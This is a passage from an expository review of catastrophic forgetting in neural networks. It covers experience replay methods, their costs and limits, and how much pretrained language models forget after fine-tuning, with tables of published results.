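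To see why this repetition did so little harm, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits until it scored 85%, then kept ten of the images. Further training on those ten alone cut its accuracy on the task to 40%, the overfitting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected. But when the network was trained on the ten images together with a second task of rotated digits, it did better on the first task than a network trained on the second task alone. Chaudhry and colleagues think the new data limit how much the network can overfit the stored examples. This works best when the tasks are related. When the rotation was so large that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, accuracy on the first task was only 30%, worse than with the ten images alone.

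Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store more information about each example. Their method, DER, saves the scores that the network gave to every class when it saw the example. The loss is

$$L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\lVert z - h(x)\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is a stored input, $z$ is the list of saved scores, $h(x)$ is the list of current scores and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A label records only that a picture shows a cat, while the scores may also record that it looks somewhat like a dog. A second version, DER++, uses both the scores and the labels.

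Buzzega and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and stored 200 images. When the network wasn't told which task an image came from, plain replay ended at 44.8% accuracy, DER at 61.9% and DER++ at 64.9%. GEM reached 25.5%, and did no better with 5,120 stored images. When the network was told the task, DER++ and plain replay were less than a point apart, so saved scores seem to help mainly with comparing classes from different tasks. The researchers also trained new networks on only the buffers, and those trained on DER's buffer were the most accurate.

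### Replay in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, replay became common for a different reason. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, a network that learned to play video games. DQN stores its most recent experiences and trains on random samples of them. Each experience consists of a game state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed.

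Consecutive moments in a game are very similar, so learning from them in order is inefficient. The agent's choices also affect its data. If it comes to prefer moving left, it mostly sees, and trains on, the left side of the screen. DQN reduces these shifts by sampling randomly from many past situations and averaging over them, which makes it a case of interleaving within a single task.

The original agent kept 1,000,000 experiences in its replay buffer, according to *Deep In-GPU Experience Replay* (2018). New experiences replace the oldest, so a buffer like this eventually holds none from an earlier task. That may be why replay only delayed SAC's forgetting in the parking experiment.

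*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) adapted replay to prevent forgetting in a method called CLEAR. It fills the buffer by reservoir sampling and trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. Because the replayed experience comes from an earlier version of the agent, which might have acted differently, CLEAR weights each replayed step by the current probability of the action divided by its probability at the time, up to a limit. For example, if the old agent had a 50% chance of moving left in some situation and the current agent has a 10% chance, the weight for that move is 0.2. CLEAR also penalises the network when its action probabilities or its predictions of future reward move away from the stored ones, much as DER does with scores.

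They tested CLEAR on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, which came round repeatedly in sequence. The table gives the average score over the whole of training:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| Sequential | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
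| CLEAR, replayed experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Most of the improvement came from replay, and the penalties added a little more. Training only on replayed experience slowed the learning of new tasks. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by inserting a fourth task at different points in the sequence. The later it came, the smaller its share of the buffer and the worse the agent learned it. When half of the training used new experience, the timing made no difference.

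### How much old data is enough

No single percentage works everywhere. A small fraction of the old data, sometimes less than 1%, can remove most of the forgetting when the network knows which task it is doing. When it has to choose among the classes of all tasks, even 10% can leave a clear gap. The results of Buzzega and colleagues for plain replay show both cases, in percent:

| Stored images | CIFAR-10, task given | CIFAR-10, task not given | Tiny ImageNet, task not given |
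|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 93.6 | 57.7 | 10.0 |
| 5,120 | 97.0 | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| All (joint training) | 98.3 | 92.2 | 60.0 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a buffer of 200 images holds 0.4% of them and a buffer of 5,120 holds about 10%. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a buffer of 200 holds one image per class, which gives almost no benefit. Even 5,120 images, about 26 per class, close less than half of the gap to joint training.

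*Heads collapse, features stay* offers an explanation for the difference. In its experiments, linear probes showed that small buffers were enough to keep the old classes separable in the hidden layers, but the output layer matched the probes only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. After long training, a network produces almost identical hidden activity for all the stored images of a class. Many different output-layer boundaries can then separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them are in the wrong place for images outside the buffer. Using a separate output layer for each task largely avoids the problem. In pretrained networks, the old classes stayed separable in the hidden layers with hardly any replay.

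In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) found similar results on the easier kind of test. They trained networks on all 20 ordered pairs of the five CIFAR-10 tasks, with a separate output layer for each task. Without replay, accuracy on the first task fell by 16 to 41 percentage points. They then tried storing up to 1,000 of the first task's 10,000 images for replay. Half of the pairs met their 10% limit on forgetting with about 100 stored images, and all of them did with 325. Replay reduced forgetting most per stored image on the pairs with the worst forgetting.

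Engineering data show the same diminishing returns. Raut, Bor and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, trained a network to predict the air flow around cars from 332 simulated designs, then adapted it to 31 designs with a new combination of features. They measured its error on older designs that it had never trained on:

| Old designs replayed | Reduction in error, compared with no replay |
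|---|---|
| 10% (33 designs) | 16–21% |
| 50% (166 designs) | 30–35% |
| 100% (332 designs) | 36–42% |

Replaying 10% of the old data brought nearly half of the benefit of full replay, but that 10% was 33 old designs, slightly more than the 31 new ones. Larger buffers may also have helped partly because they meant more training. Every run lasted 500 passes through its own training set, so training took 181,500 presentations with full replay and 15,500 without any.

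The size of the buffer relative to the new data can be more informative than the fraction of old data it holds. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), an image classifier received five new examples at a time. With 80 stored examples, replay was accurate and stable, but old data made up about 94% of each update. The paper argues convincingly that this is close to ordinary training on a growing pool of data.

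Small studies sometimes seem to show a threshold in how much replay is needed. In *Universe Routing* (2026), a model learned to assign physics and statistics questions to categories, then learned new categories. Its accuracy on the old ones was 12% with no replay, 59% with 5% replay, 99% with 10% and 93% with 20%. The paper describes a sharp threshold between 5% and 10%, but the buffers at those two levels held only 14 and 29 examples. The scores are also consistent with a test of 76 questions, in which case the drop from 99% to 93% would be four answers. The large rise is real enough, but it would probably occur at a somewhat different replay level with other data.

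More replay does not always help. In *CL²GEC* (2025), which tested language models on correcting grammar in Chinese texts from several disciplines, most scores peaked when 2% or 5% of the old data was replayed, not 10%. In reinforcement learning, very little old data can be enough. CLEAR forgot only slightly more with its smallest buffer, which held 5 million of 900 million frames (about 0.6%), than with its largest, although training also repeatedly returned to earlier tasks.

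### Does clever selection beat random choice?

Mostly it does not, once every class or task has enough examples in the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues compared four storage rules on their CIFAR-100 tasks. Besides reservoir sampling and the ring buffer, they tried two rules that choose deliberately. One stores the images closest to the average hidden activity of their class. The other, based on k-means clustering, finds several typical patterns within each class and stores the images nearest to those. Average accuracy in percent was:

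| Storage rule | 1 image per class | 3 | 5 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir (random) | 53.1 | 59.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Ring buffer (most recent) | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| Closest to class average | 56.6 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| K-means | 56.6 | 60.1 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

With one image per class, the three balanced rules were within half a point of each other, even though the ring buffer just keeps the most recent image of each class. Their advantage over reservoir sampling therefore came from balancing the classes. With five or more images per class, reservoir sampling did better, and at 13 it matched joint training. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that a ring buffer leaves much of its memory unused early on and that its old examples never change, which encourages overfitting. Accuracy varied by up to four points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

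Other comparisons also found little or no benefit from selecting stored examples more carefully than at random. In tests by Buzzega and colleagues, a method that selects stored images by their gradients reached 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,120 images and no task information, against 82.5% for random storage. Raut and colleagues chose each old car design to differ as much as possible in shape from those already chosen. This reduced the error by one or two points more than random choice when the buffer held 10% of the designs, but gave no consistent advantage with larger buffers.

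iCaRL's selection rule, called herding, aims at something slightly different. It picks images one at a time so that the average hidden activity of the chosen set stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class. Suppose a class has three images whose activity is a single number, 1, 2 or 6, with an average of 3. Herding picks the 2 first, because it is closest to 3. It then picks the 6, since 2 and 6 average 4 while 2 and 1 average 1.5. The order of the list lets iCaRL shrink a class's quota by cutting from the end. With ten classes at a time, Rebuffi and colleagues got 64.1% with these averages and 64.5% with averages over all the original images. So herding represents a class well, but they did not test it against a random choice of images.

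Replay can also favor some stored examples over others. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) more often replayed the experiences on which the agent's predictions had been most wrong, and the agent learned more efficiently. They aimed to speed up learning of a single game, so their gains are little evidence of how well an agent keeps older skills.

Leaving whole tasks out of the replayed data does far more harm than choosing examples badly within tasks. *RECALL* (2026) tested replay on a robot model trained on new recordings of how to recover from mistakes. Replaying all the earlier data gave a success rate of 72.4% over all tasks, and replaying one broad subset gave 68.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the replayed data covered only the tasks in the new recordings, the model got worse at other tasks, and a penalty on changing important weights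 did not reliably prevent this.

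## What does replay cost, and where does it fail?

Replaying every old task in full removes the risk of leaving one out, but the amount of training then grows much faster than the amount of data. Suppose ten tasks of equal size arrive in turn, and a developer retrains the network on all the data so far after each arrival. The first round covers one task, the second covers two, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tasks' worth of data, compared with 10 for training on each task once. For $T$ tasks the total is $T(T+1)/2$, which is 5,050 for a hundred tasks.

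A fixed replay share stops this growth. If old examples fill a fraction $r$ of every batch, each new task after the first costs $1/(1-r)$ task-loads, however many tasks came before. The table gives the totals in task-loads:

| Training at each arrival | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 10 | 100 |
| Old data fill a fifth of every batch | 12.25 | 124.75 |
| New data plus a tenth of all old data | 14.5 | 595 |
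| Old data fill half of every batch | 19 | 199 |
| All data so far | 55 | 5,050 |

Replaying a tenth of the old data adds little training at first, but the total amount of replay still grows with the square of the number of tasks. Giving replay a fixed share of training avoids this growth because each old task is replayed less and less. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that this can be enough because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it.

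The figure of 55 also depends on needing an up-to-date network after every task. Retraining after every second task takes 30 task-loads, and retraining once, after all ten tasks have arrived, takes 10.

### Replay takes room from new data

A developer who uses replay with a fixed training budget has to train less on the new data. Thede, Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Replay on Demand* (2026) by continuing to train Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a language model with 12 billion weights, on German text. They could replay the model's original pretraining data. At the start, the model's loss on held-out German text was 2.478. They averaged the drop in test accuracy over four groups of multiple-choice tests, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

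| Replay share | Final loss on German text | Rise in loss on old data | Drop in test accuracy (points) | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 65%, longer run | 1.808 | 0.051 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Chosen during training (24% on average) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

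A 17% replay share removed 70% of the rise in loss on old data and sacrificed only about 2% of the improvement in German. A 65% share removed 87% of the rise and sacrificed about 12% of the improvement. Doubling the budget recovered most of the lost improvement in German. Each row is a single run, so the small differences mean little.

The last row is Thede and colleagues' own method, which sets the replay share during training. At each step it draws twice as many passages as it will use, half old and half new. An old passage's score is how much its loss has risen since the start. A new passage's score is the gap between its current loss and its loss under a reference model already trained fully on German. The model then trains on the higher-scoring half. For example, an old passage whose loss has risen from 1.2 to 1.5 scores 0.3, so it ranks above a new passage with a loss of 2.0 and a reference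 loss of 1.8, which scores 0.2. All old passages score zero at first, so replay starts at zero and reaches 19 to 32% of the batch late in training, depending on the model and the new data.

This spares the developer a search for the right share, but the token count doesn't include the compute needed to score every candidate passage at every step or to train the reference model. Training the reference model may take only modest compute, since a reference with 4 billion weights worked about as well as a full-sized one for a model with 9 billion.

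Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, found the same trade-off in a method that uses no gradients. Evolution strategies try hundreds of random variations of the current weights and move towards the ones that earn the most reward. One small network learned to control three simulated bodies in turn: a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and a two-legged walker. While it learned each new body, Pitzalis and colleagues added 12, 192 or 288 trials on earlier ones. With 12 trials, the network only partly kept its old skills. With 192, it kept them and still learned well. With 288, it kept them better still but learned the later bodies less well. Three tasks and one network are weak evidence for any particular best amount, but they suggest that the trade-off does not depend on gradient descent.

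Some evidence that replay harms new learning is weaker than it looks. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, tested seven methods on CIFAR-100 with buffers of 2,000 to 10,000 images. As the buffer grew, accuracy on the newest classes fell for five of the methods, including iCaRL, where it dropped from 84.6% to 80.2%. But in the standard class-incremental setup they followed, the output layer is biased towards recent classes, which inflates accuracy on the newest ones. A larger buffer removes some of that bias, which may account for part of the fall.

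He and colleagues also derived the effect for linear networks. With $p$ weights, $n$ new examples, $s$ stored examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error on the new task includes a term close to

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{p-n-s-1}$$

when there are more weights than examples. With 3,000 weights, 1,000 new examples and $\sigma$ = 0.02, this term is 0.0008 for 500 stored examples and 0.13 for 1,990. As the examples approach the weights in number, the network can fit the noise in the labels only with extreme weights. Once there are more examples than weights, more replay helps again. In that range, however, the formula gives the same error on the new task no matter how far apart the tasks are. This can hold only if the stored examples follow the new task's rule, so the theory is a poor guide to tasks that conflict.

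### Storage or computing

In most replay experiments, computation is scarcer than storage. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so iCaRL's buffer of 2,000 images takes about 6 megabytes. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, takes about 45 megabytes. All 50,000 training images take 154 megabytes, as much as three or four copies of the network.

The difference is larger for language models. The German experiment used about 14.2 billion old and new tokens in total. At four bytes per token, they take up 57 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 12 billion weights on 12.5 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would take ten days, and the longer run with 65% replay would take about ten days more.

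Storage does become the limit when data never stop arriving, as with the factory sensors described earlier, or when a small device must learn on its own. An agent that replays all its experience may look stable, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that this only shifts the difficulty to storage or computation that grows without limit.

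Compression is a good option when storage is limited. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, storing ten times as many images raised plain replay's score by about 25 points. Compressing the images tenfold would give roughly the same gain without using more space, provided they kept the information the network needs. Generating examples is a less attractive way to save space because it requires training a generator. A thesis on replay, *Continual Learning* (2020), notes that saving raw data is much faster than training a model to memorise them. Generative replay therefore saves storage by using more computation, which is the more expensive resource, so it makes most sense when the developer is not allowed to keep the data.

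### Data that the developer can't keep

The law may require an organisation to delete old training data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, and people can, with exceptions, demand its erasure. A hospital that trains a model on patients' scans might later have to delete some of them. Licences can also make old data unavailable. If a publisher licenses its archive for three years, a model updated in the fourth year may have to be trained without it.

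Replay handles a single deletion well in future training because, as the thesis points out, erasing a stored example is enough to stop rehearsing it. But the current weights still reflect the deleted example, and so does any generator that trained on it. Ordinary forgetting does not replace deletion, because much of what a network seems to forget is still recoverable.

Many developers never had the old data, because companies often build on models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Thede and colleagues lacked the original data for Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they replayed Nemotron's data instead. German training without replay lowered the test accuracy of the Qwen model with 9 billion weights by 10.8 points, and a 17% share of substitute data reduced the drop to 5.2. For Nemotron, the same share of its own data had reduced the drop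 from 9.6 points to 6.7. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that substitute data protected accuracy less than original data did.

The substitute data worked less well for measuring forgetting. With 17% replay, Qwen's loss on them rose by only 0.035, compared with 0.420 without replay. By this measure, replay had removed more than 90% of the forgetting, but the drop in test accuracy had only halved. Thede and colleagues explain that their formula for the damage applies near a minimum of the loss, and Qwen is not at a minimum on Nemotron's data because it never trained on them in this mixture. It can lower its loss on these data by learning the substitute, which hides damage elsewhere. Their method uses this loss to decide what to replay, and with Qwen it lost 6.1 points, more than simple replay at 17%. Reasoning and mathematics accounted for most of the gap.

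A model can also generate its own text for replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this removed forgetting entirely in a small experiment and reduced it in larger models. The best results came from penalising changes in the model's probabilities for each next word, which retains more than the text alone does. The amount of forgetting still depended on the size of the model, the amount of data and the learning rate.

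### Few examples, many repetitions

A small buffer saves space but makes the network train on the same old examples repeatedly. Suppose a new task has 10,000 images, the buffer holds 200 old ones, and each batch is half old and half new. In one pass through the new images, the network trains on each stored image 50 times. After 20 passes, it has trained on each new image 20 times and each stored image 1,000 times.

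Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggested that new data limit the resulting overfitting, at least when the tasks are related. However, *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2021 study by Eli Verwimp and colleagues in which replay could still harm generalisation. Replay kept the weights in a region where the old tasks' loss was low, but it could pull them towards an unstable part of that region, where the network generalised less well.

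The developer can avoid the repetition by shuffling the 200 old images in with the 10,000 new ones, so that the network sees all of them equally often. The old images then make up only 2% of each batch and protect much less against forgetting. Randomly altering the stored images each time they are used, for instance by cropping or flipping them, reduces the repetition without reducing their share of each batch. A larger buffer does the same, and is usually the simplest remedy where storage is cheap.

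### When replay increases forgetting

Rehearsing an old example can make a network worse at old material. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove this for linear networks that have more weights than examples. They assume that the labels contain no noise, that a single set of weights solves every task, and that training on each task continues until its loss is zero.

A network with three weights shows how it happens. The old task has two examples, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), both with a target of 0. Weights of zero already solve it. The new task has the input (0, 1, 0) with a target of 1. The table shows where training ends when the network rehearses different old examples alongside the new one:

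| Replayed | Final weights | Output for (1, 0, 0), target 0 | Output for (1, 1, 1), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both old examples | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, learning the new task causes an error on only the second old example. Replaying that example removes the error but lowers the first weight, which causes an error on the first example. The total squared error still falls from 1 to 0.25, so replay helps in this case. Now suppose there were ten old tasks, with (1, 0, 0) in all of them and (1, 1, 1) in only one. The squared errors over the ten tasks would add up to 1 without replay and 2.5 with it. As the number of tasks grows, average forgetting shrinks towards zero without replay but stays at 0.25 with it.

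Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks in which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. The two tasks are nearly alike, so they interfere little at first. Adding the replayed examples to the new task's data shifts the angle between the tasks towards 45°, where forgetting peaks. In their setting, replay does not increase forgetting if the network would have forgotten nothing without it. It also does not increase forgetting on average, over random shared solutions, if the smallest angle between the two tasks exceeds 45°.

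Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found a mild version of the effect in an ordinary network that learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, with no indication of the task at test time. Replaying two images from the first task increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. When the network learned 0 and 1 first and then 6 and 7, replay helped from the start. They suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that a couple of images misrepresent the boundary between them. Because a few more images fixed the problem, it matters little for buffers of a practical size. The theorem is more worrying, since it still holds when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

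### Mixing or reviewing afterwards

Replay normally mixes old examples with new ones. In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network might do better if it learned the new task first, then reviewed the old tasks one at a time. They analysed linear networks with more weights than examples, random inputs and a buffer divided equally among the old tasks. They also assumed that the network had never trained on the stored examples, although in ordinary replay it has. With two tasks, the network forgets less with mixing when the tasks are similar and the labels are clean. It forgets less with later review when the weights that solve the two tasks are far enough apart or the labels are noisy enough.

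They then built a hybrid that mixes in most old tasks but replays the least similar one at the end. It measures similarity by the angle between the tasks' gradients. On three image datasets, each split into five tasks, the hybrid raised final accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points. With 20 tasks, it gained 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet.

Forgetting fell most, from 15.2 points to 1.9, when the images of one Tiny ImageNet task were corrupted to make it less like the others. Final accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 55.1%, so mean accuracy just after learning each task must have dropped from about 65% to 57%. The closing review preserved accuracy on the old tasks largely by giving up accuracy on the newest one.

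The order in which tasks first arrive can matter even when the network replays all earlier data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* analyses full replay in a simplified model where each input combines a useful signal with noise. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first made those with weaker signals easier to learn and helped prevent forgetting. The supporting experiments used synthetic data, and developers can seldom choose which task arrives first.

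### What separate training misses

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that even if a network trained in stages forgot nothing, it would not match one trained on all the data together, because some patterns show up only when a network sees data from different stages side by side.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates this. A network first learned to tell odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even digits in noisy images, which draws on both tasks. Networks trained on both tasks together did better than networks trained on one after the other, even when the latter forgot nothing from the first task.

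The main experiments removed any difference between tasks. Hess and colleagues split image collections at random into four chunks and compared four ways of training:

- Sequential training on one chunk after another.
- An ensemble, which saves a copy of the sequential network after each chunk and combines the hidden activity of all the copies. It can't lose anything that an earlier copy had learned.
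- Incremental joint training, which continues training the same network on all the chunks so far.
- Joint training from scratch on all four chunks.

They then trained a linear probe on the hidden activity, using all the data, so a bias in the output layer could not affect the result. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, after the fourth chunk. ImageNet-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. The networks in the last column learned without labels, with a method called Barlow Twins.

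| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 64.6 | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| Ensemble | 70.4 | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| Incremental joint | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| Joint from scratch | 75.2 | 83.7 | 76.4 |

Hess and colleagues attribute the gap between sequential training and the ensemble to forgetting. They attribute the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training to "co-observation", the benefit of seeing the data together, and the last gap to lost plasticity. On CIFAR-100 the gaps are 5.8, 3.9 and 0.9 points. On ImageNet-100 with labels, forgetting and missing co-observation account for similar gaps of 2.3 and 2.2 points. The gap between the ensemble and joint training persisted with 8 and 12 chunks.

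The ensemble only approximates a network that never forgets, because each copy came from a network that was forgetting as it trained. That forgetting may have made later chunks harder to learn. Hess and colleagues checked this by building the ensemble from networks that used knowledge distillation, and the ensemble improved little or not at all. Overfitting is harder to rule out. Every stage had the same number of training steps, so a sequential CIFAR-100 network made 100 passes through each chunk of 12,500 images, while the incremental joint network made 25 passes through all 50,000 in its last stage. Some of what they call co-observation may be the ordinary benefit of more varied data.

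Replay recovers some of this benefit. On ImageNet-100 with labels, storing about 3% of each earlier chunk gave 79.4%, below the ensemble. Storing about 15% matched the ensemble, and storing about 30% reached 81.3%, a third of the way from the ensemble to incremental joint training. Without labels, storing 30% closed about 60% of the corresponding gap. Knowledge distillation, which stores no old images, came close to the ensemble in the labelled test but did not pass it.

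Hess and colleagues expect co-observation to matter less when a developer makes small adjustments to a large pretrained network, where forgetting usually does more damage, and more when continued pretraining changes the network broadly. Their largest tests used moderate-sized image networks, so its importance for large language models is unknown.

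## How much do pretrained language models forget, and what is done about it?

Pretraining covers so many subjects that researchers can't retest a language model on every old task. Instead, they compare its scores on general exams before and after the new training, test its recall of particular facts, or check behaviors that earlier fine-tuning added, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Many also track the loss on text similar to the pretraining data. The results range from models that score no better than guessing to models that hardly change.

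### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained several open models on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines. None of the tasks resembled the general tests that they gave the models before and after. The table shows average scores in percent:

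| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion weights | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. LLaMA and both BLOOMZ models ended at about that level. Alpaca, which is LLaMA after further training on 52,000 varied instructions, kept more of its scores on all three tests. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 of those instructions into LLaMA's training on the five tasks, its score on one part of the knowledge test fell from 34.7% to 30.0%, compared with 26.8% without them.

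Luo and colleagues found that the average relative loss in knowledge rose from 9.5% in the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.4% in the largest. They concluded that larger models forget more, but acknowledge that the difference mostly reflects where each model started. The smallest model started only two points above guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall.

Some of the changes were improvements. The largest BLOOMZ model favored the stereotyped version of sentences about physical appearance 75% of the time before the five tasks and 64% of the time afterward.

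Fine-tuning can erase a model's recall of facts much faster than it lowers the model's exam scores. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer of 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse.

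One cause was that as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that data. Fine-tuning on a new person therefore starts with a large error, which produces large weight changes. The attention patterns, which determine what earlier words the model draws on, stayed stable throughout. A tiny network with no attention layers showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where transformers are thought to store facts.

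Replaying data about the original people reduced the collapse in recall and helped it recover, but did not prevent the initial drop. Palit, Zucchet and colleagues later showed that such an early collapse can make facts impossible to recall without erasing them, so the damage is not necessarily permanent.

### What released models lost

Developers do not usually train released models on five narrow tasks in a row. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 released models with the versions they started from, on 12 public benchmarks. It counted changes on individual questions instead of comparing average scores, because averages can hide forgetting. A model whose score falls from 80% to 70% may have lost 10 correct answers in every 100 questions, or lost 25 and gained 15.

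They then subtracted the answers that a model could lose by luck alone. If a model answers $a_{\text{pre}}$ of the questions correctly before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ afterwards, and each question has $k$ options, the correction is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses gets three answers wrong for every one it gets right, so if 20% of its answers are wrong, about 6.7% are lucky guesses. Multiplying that share by the later error rate of 30% gives 2 percentage points of apparent forgetting with no loss of knowledge. The correction doesn't cover answers the model knows only shakily and gives on some attempts but not others.

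Forgetting was low to moderate in most cases. Models trained further on large collections of code or mathematics forgot a little in every category, and the mathematics models forgot more than the code models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, reduced performance most in knowledge and culture but improved it in mathematics. Larger models generally forgot less.

Part of the loss came from the format of the models' answers. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then add a block of code, which made the answer hard to score. Showing the model a few sample answers first reduced the problem.

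These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues. The developers of released models choose broad data and presumably discard training runs that damage general ability, so Harmon and colleagues measured the forgetting that remains after these precautions, while Luo and colleagues measured the effect of narrow training without them.

### Why broad pretraining protects

The idea that earlier learning protects a network is almost as old as the original finding. At a 1993 workshop, Phil Hetherington, who had worked on the problem with Ken McRae, presented networks that first trained on many items of the same type as the later ones. According to French's report of the workshop, this pretraining nearly eliminated interference. New items produced hidden patterns that overlapped less in the pretrained network than in an untrained one. Hetherington measured forgetting by how quickly a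 network relearned the old items, which is a more lenient test than checking whether it still gives the old answers.

The earlier formula for overlapping hidden activity explains why this should work. Damage is the error on the new example multiplied by its overlap with old ones, and pretraining can reduce both. For example, a network that has already been trained on a lot of German makes smaller errors on a new German text.

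Larger pretrained networks also seem to forget less. A 2022 study led by Ramasesh found this effect, although Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier found that widening a network trained from scratch hardly changed the share of accuracy it lost. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, summarise the 2022 study's suggested explanation that hidden patterns become closer to perpendicular to one another as models grow. They also cite work that found pretrained weights in flatter regions of the loss, where the same change in weights does less damage.

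Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put numbers on the effect of size. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, such as emails, legal documents and mathematics problems, in 1,500 runs. A single formula predicted the loss on the original kind of text afterwards:

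$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of different tokens (words or pieces of words) in the new data, and $p$ is the share of old data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. More new data means more forgetting, and a larger model means less. For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the fitted constants give these rises in loss:

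| Model size | No old data | 1% old data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the formula, old data has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers $B$ is 544, so a 1% share of old data multiplies the effective model size by 6.4. Bethune and colleagues summarise this by saying that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, which slightly overstates the result. By the same calculation, ignoring the constant $E$, a 1% share removes 96% of the rise for mathematics problems but only about half for English Wikipedia.

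The larger models had also trained on more text, so these experiments don't separate the effect of size from that of the amount of pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* separates the two and finds that larger models forgot less than smaller ones pretrained to the same loss, but that longer pretraining led to more forgetting when size stayed fixed.

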